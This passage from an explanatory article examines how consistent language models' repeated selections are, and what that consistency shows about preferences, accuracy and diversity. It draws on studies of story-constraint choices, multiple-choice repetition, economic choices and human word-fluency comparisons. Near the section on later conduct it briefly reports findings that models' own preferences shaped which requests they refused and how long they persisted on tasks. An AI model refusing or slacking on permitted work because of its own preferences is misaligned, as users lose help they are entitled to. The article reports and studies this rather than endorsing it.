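| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.247 | 30 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.235 | 20 | 24 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.221 | 20 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.218 | 25 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.190 | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.153 | 5 | 10 |
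| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.136 | 7 | 6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.120 | 4 | 9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.072 | 3 | 0 |

The program correctly attributed 83% of the selections from the five most consistent models but only 18% of those from the other five. It also attributed too many selections to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's selections are so alike that any selection containing a few of the items that model picks most often probably has several GPT-5.5 selections among its nearest neighbours.

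Consistency makes a model easier to recognize, but its choices also have to differ from those of other models. Two models that always picked the same 20 constraints would be perfectly consistent and impossible to tell apart. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 have almost the same mean Jaccard similarity, but Claude's choices seem more distinctive, because the program recognized more of its selections and attributed fewer of other models' selections to it. A model with a low recognition rate may still have a profile, since preferences too weak to see in a single selection may be clear in the selection frequencies from 30.

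The test used one prompt, so it doesn't show whether a profile stays the same when the instructions change. The main KAIST experiment suggests that part of it does. Jung and colleagues found that Style constraints make up a quarter of the list but received about 35% of all picks, and this share did not change meaningfully between the three types of instruction. But with the Creativity-focused instruction, models picked Setting constraints 36% more often than with the Basic one, Event constraints 19% less often and Character constraints 29% less often.

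### Equal scores for different choices

Two models can have identical scores and still favour different options. In the small example, the runs were {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}. Suppose another model produces {G, H, I}, {G, H, J} and {G, A, B}. The pattern is the same with different letters, so mean Jaccard similarity is again 0.3 and the effective number (EN) is again 4.76, even though the first model picks A in every run and the second picks G.

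Jung and colleagues found something similar when they gave GPT-5 two opposite roles. The Optimistic role is a hopeful writer who shows people overcoming difficulties, and the Pessimistic role is a cynical writer who exposes "futility, moral compromise, and human limitations".

| Instruction | Mean Jaccard | EN | Different constraints picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.337 | 39.9 | 109 |
| Pessimistic | 0.324 | 41.0 | 110 |

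The instruction had an effect that these figures hardly show. Jung and colleagues found that the two roles led GPT-5 to clearly different parts of the list.

A simple way to measure such a difference is to compare each run in one cell with each run in the other and count the options they share. The mean overlap is the sum, over all options, of the option's selection frequency in one cell times its frequency in the other. It is 0.56 (5/9) between the two invented models, compared with an average of 1.33 between runs of the same model. GPT-5's runs share about 10.0 options within the Optimistic cell and 9.7 within the Pessimistic one. If the role had no effect on its choices, runs from different cells would share nearly as many, so a lower overlap between the cells means that the choices changed more.

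### The KAIST map

Jung and colleagues show what each model picks on a map they call the Narrative Landscape. They start with how often each constraint is selected in each of 18 cells, which makes each constraint a point in 18 dimensions. *Principal component analysis* reduces these to two. The first axis is the direction in which the points vary most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. Each constraint has a fixed place on the resulting map, and contour lines show where a model's picks concentrate.

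The map can show differences that don't appear in the scores. With the Basic instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 have close Jaccard similarities, 0.201 and 0.186, but Gemini's contours cover more of the upper part of the map, while Claude's extend further into the lower part. The maps for the Optimistic and Pessimistic roles differ in the same way.

But the map is easy to overinterpret. Two constraints are close together if the same models pick them about equally often, even if their content is unrelated, so a region of the map is not a literary theme. The contours also depend on where the 200 points lie. Jung and colleagues describe Qwen-Max's contours as simple and centred near the origin, but any model that picked all constraints about equally often would have contours that follow the overall distribution of points. For Qwen-Max, the map mostly repeats what its high EN already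 shows.

Two dimensions can also distort distances. Suppose four models each had 20 favourite constraints that no other model picked. The four groups of favourites would be equally far apart in the full data, but four points on a flat sheet cannot all be the same distance from one another. Some groups would appear too close together on the map, perhaps even on top of one another. Jung and colleagues do not discuss how much of the total variation their two axes retain. The map would be a good summary if they retained 90%, but would hide most of the differences at 30%.

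When two cells look different on the map, it is best to go back to the frequencies and list the constraints that differ most between them. Drawing the map separately for two random halves of the runs would also show which features are stable. Even a perfect map of this kind cannot show whether a model alternates between several lists, because it uses only selection frequencies. Chae and colleagues drew a different map, in which each point is one whole selection and similar selections are close together. There, two separate lists could appear as two clusters.

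### Consistent answers can be wrong

The KAIST task has no correct answers, but many tasks do, and on those a model can keep repeating a wrong answer. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked open-weight models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers matched. Small models, with 2 to 10 billion parameters, typically answered 50% to 85% of questions consistently. Medium-sized models, with 50 to 80 billion parameters, were much more consistent.

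An earlier version, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), gives the results for each model. The table shows some of these results for MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, and MedQA, a medical exam with five.

| Model and test | Temperature | Consistently answered | Correct among these | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, MMLU-Redux | 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 65% |
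| Llama 3 8B Instruct, MMLU-Redux | 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 62% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, MMLU-Redux | 1.0 | 98% | 71% | 68% |
| BioMistral 7B, MedQA | 0.3 | 75% | 34% | 37% |
| BioMistral 7B, MedQA | 0.7 | 34% | 20% | 33% |

Mixtral was almost perfectly consistent, but it consistently gave the wrong answer to 29% of the questions. For Llama, consistency was a useful sign that an answer was correct, especially at temperature 1.0, where an answer needed a high probability to appear nine times. BioMistral's consistency was misleading, because at temperature 0.7 its repeated answers were correct only about as often as random guesses among five options.

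Pinhanez and colleagues also found that, across models, accuracy among consistent answers correlates with overall accuracy at low temperatures. This does not imply that more consistent models are more accurate. Some of the correlation is automatic, because most answers are consistent at low temperatures. In the earlier version, the correlation on MMLU-Redux was 0.70 at temperature 0.3 but only 0.08 at 0.7.

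Newer studies, some with larger models, support the same conclusion. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive but weak correlation between agreement and correctness, between 0.20 and 0.59. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even when its agreement score was at least 0.8. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

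Althoubi's own experiment tested whether reasoning before answering makes agreement more trustworthy. He had two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 answer each problem eight times with a written chain of reasoning and eight times without. He then used the usual formula for agreement between runs to calculate the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, reasoning raised this chance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, across both sizes and five benchmarks.

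Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. Reasoning models can therefore make fewer mistakes but repeat the remaining ones more consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error *self-consistent* if 15 sampled answers and the greedy answer all give the same wrong result. Any method that relies on disagreement between runs to detect errors will miss these.

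A model's consistency can be a warning sign. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts, which is a broader property than repeating an answer. Among models with similar benchmark scores, the more consistent ones were more likely to make known medical mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where mistakes occurred.

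### Preference, indifference and habit

Jung and colleagues define a narrative preference as the order of priority that a model's selections reveal under a particular prompt. By that definition, any stable profile is a preference. In everyday language, the word also implies that someone chooses a thing for what it is. A person who prefers tea chooses it wherever it appears on the menu and however the waiter phrases the question.

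A model's choices can vary even when it follows a rigid position rule, as with the invented model that always takes the first 20 constraints. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) asked models to choose among four meaningless labels, ZK, MP, RV and QT, in changing orders. Grok 3 picked the first option in all 50 answers, so the label it picked changed with the order. It picked RV 11 times, close to the 12.5 expected by chance, and someone looking only at the labels would see no strong preference for or against RV.

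Indifference is harder to recognize, because a model that finds several options equally good still has to pick something. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied this with investments, where researchers can make one option better or worse by a known amount. Twelve models chose between assets with different expected returns and risks. Buchanan and Foster treat the score that a model gives each answer before sampling as the value of that option. At temperature 1, the odds between two options are then

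exp(difference between their scores).

When a model chooses one of two options 90% of the time, their scores differ by 2.2. When it chooses one 55% of the time, they differ by only 0.2. If being listed first adds 0.5 to an option's score, the model chooses the 90% option 94% of the time when it is first and 85% when it is second. It chooses the 55% option 67% of the time when it is first but only 43% when it is second, so changing the order changes which option the model chooses most often.

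This matches what Buchanan and Foster observed. The models ranked assets consistently, avoided those that were clearly worse, and were all averse to risk. But the strength of their preferences changed with the order of the options and when the researchers added a plainly inferior third option. These shifts changed a model's choices only when it was close to indifferent. One way to test for indifference is therefore to improve the less popular option slightly. A small discount on the product a shopping agent chooses less often should change its choice if it is nearly indifferent, but not if it has a strong preference.

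A highly consistent model may still be indifferent between the options. With one prompt, a model in Żatuchin's lottery experiment nearly always gave the same ticket. No ticket is better than another, so the model may simply have learned a habit.

The wording of a prompt can change what a model's choices mean. Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to select the constraints that would contribute most to narrative quality and, separately, those that would be easiest to execute. It picked Style constraints most often both times, but when asked about ease, it picked Style 11% less often, Event 22% more often, and Character 13% more often. The researchers conclude that the preference for Style is not just a preference for what the model does well. This conclusion depends on GPT-4.1 being able to judge what it does well, which the experiment did not test.

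### Whether choices predict later conduct

If a model's choices reflect preferences, those preferences might also influence what it does in other tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. The models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Their choices were orderly enough that a ranking fitted to some of them correctly predicted 94.4% of the rest.

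The researchers then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. For each task, a model wrote one text for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of language models judged the texts without being told which outcome each was written for. The text for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the models apparently did not try harder for the outcomes they had ranked high.

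The models could write better when told to. Texts written with an explicit appeal for effort beat texts without one 76.8% of the time. The promised outcome could matter too, since texts that would fund something harmful beat texts with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. So the missing effect is probably not due to judges being unable to tell good texts from bad.

Preferences do seem to affect some kinds of behaviour other than the quality of a model's writing. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when a task earned a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive it. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between tasks and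 then had to carry them out. They had stable preferences for certain kinds of work, and these were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. These results suggest that preferences affect what a model chooses to do more than how well it performs.

Even a clear judgement may not lead to the expected decision. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, described two patients who needed the same kidney. One had damaged their health by drinking, smoking or using drugs. Models and people held patients about equally responsible for such behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient, compared with 9.4% of the choices by reasoning models and 24.7% by other models. Most models preferred to decide at random.

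Hosseini and colleagues argue that the models were consistent but followed a different moral rule from most people, since the models rated it as unfair to allocate the kidney on the basis of past behaviour. Someone who had seen only the responsibility ratings would have predicted their decisions incorrectly.

Jung and colleagues reply to such doubts that choices can agree within one domain even when they do not carry over to another. They cite work by David Rozado, who found similar results from standard political tests and from analyses of models' own texts. They also cite Goyanes and colleagues, who found that models' political attitudes were only weakly related to broad personality scores but much more strongly related to other political measures. By this reasoning, a model's choices of story constraints are more likely to predict how it writes fiction than how it behaves as a shopping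 agent.

That is plausible, but the group has not tested it. A direct test would have the same models write stories without seeing the list. Readers who did not know the source could then record which constraints each story matched. Researchers could compare how often the stories matched each constraint with how often the models chose it in the selection task.

### When low diversity is a fault

A model should tell different kinds of jokes when it is repeatedly asked for one, but it should give the same answer each time it is asked the same arithmetic problem. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*, sort requests into eight categories according to what should vary. The table shows five of their examples.

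| Request | What should vary |
|---|---|
| The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| The number of divisors of 196 | The method, but not the answer |
| A roll of an imaginary six-sided die | The number, with equal chances |
| A riddle | The creative elements |
| A good Mother's Day gift | The views or perspectives |

The ideal EN is 1 for the first request and 6 for the die, where a lower value means the model is not rolling fairly. The other requests have no obvious target. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers, but the prompt does not require them to be equally likely, and Jain and colleagues think it may be acceptable for a model to favour the best-known ones.

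The answer also depends on who sees the repetition. A novelist who asks once for 20 story constraints sees only one selection. She cares whether it is good, and she cannot tell whether the next user will get the same one. A publisher who receives hundreds of stories planned with the same model will notice if they all use the same constraints.

A repetitive model can make good selections. Chae and colleagues had their ten models rate all 300 selections for qualities such as originality and coherence, without revealing which model had made them. GPT-5.5, by far the most consistent of the ten, was among those whose selections most judges scored highly. The researchers did not check these ratings against human opinion, but the result is still a reason not to treat a low EN as a sign of poor quality.

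### Comparisons with people

Researchers often compare a model's choices with people's to decide whether the model's are unusually narrow. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) used the phonemic fluency task, in which people have one minute to say as many words as they can beginning with a certain letter. They had answers from 106 people for the letter F, and prompted each model 106 times in separate sessions. Each prompt asked the model to imitate one participant and gave that person's age, education and number of correct words.

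The table shows results for the people and some of the models. Each row covers about 1,790 words in total, so the counts are comparable.

| Source | Different words | Words from only one person or session |
|---|---|---|
| 106 people | 476 | 201 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 193 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 158 | 40 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 110 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 20 |

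Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest vocabulary of the models analysed, but it used fewer than half as many different words as the people did. The gap would probably grow with more participants. Judging by the words that came up only once, another person would add about 1.9 new words and another Claude session about 0.7. Newer models often had smaller vocabularies than older ones. Turning on reasoning mode reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's vocabulary from 226 words to 137, although GPT-5.2's vocabulary grew slightly at higher reasoning settings.

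These figures compare many people who each answered once with one model that answered many times. The people differ in what they have read, where they grew up and which words come to mind first, while every session with a model starts from the same network. A closer human comparison would be one person who took the test 106 times and forgot it after each attempt. That person might repeat "fun", "fire" and "fan" as often as a model does. The study shows that one model is a poor substitute for a group of people, but not that it is more repetitive than an individual.

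Qiu and colleagues also tried a fairer comparison using a mix of models. For each of the 106 participants, they drew an answer from a randomly chosen model, and they repeated this 1,000 times. The mixed groups used 179 different words on average and never more than 214, so they were less varied than Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. The models' vocabularies overlapped too much for mixing to help. On average, 74% of the words in the smaller of two models' vocabularies also appeared in the larger.

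The same distinction matters when researchers use sessions in place of survey participants. Hosseini and colleagues ran ten sessions per condition with each model and treated each session as a new participant, but individual models often gave the same answer in most trials. Ten matching answers from one model are evidence about that model, but they are little evidence of whether ten different models would agree. So in their charts, Hosseini and colleagues base the confidence intervals for groups of models on the differences between models.
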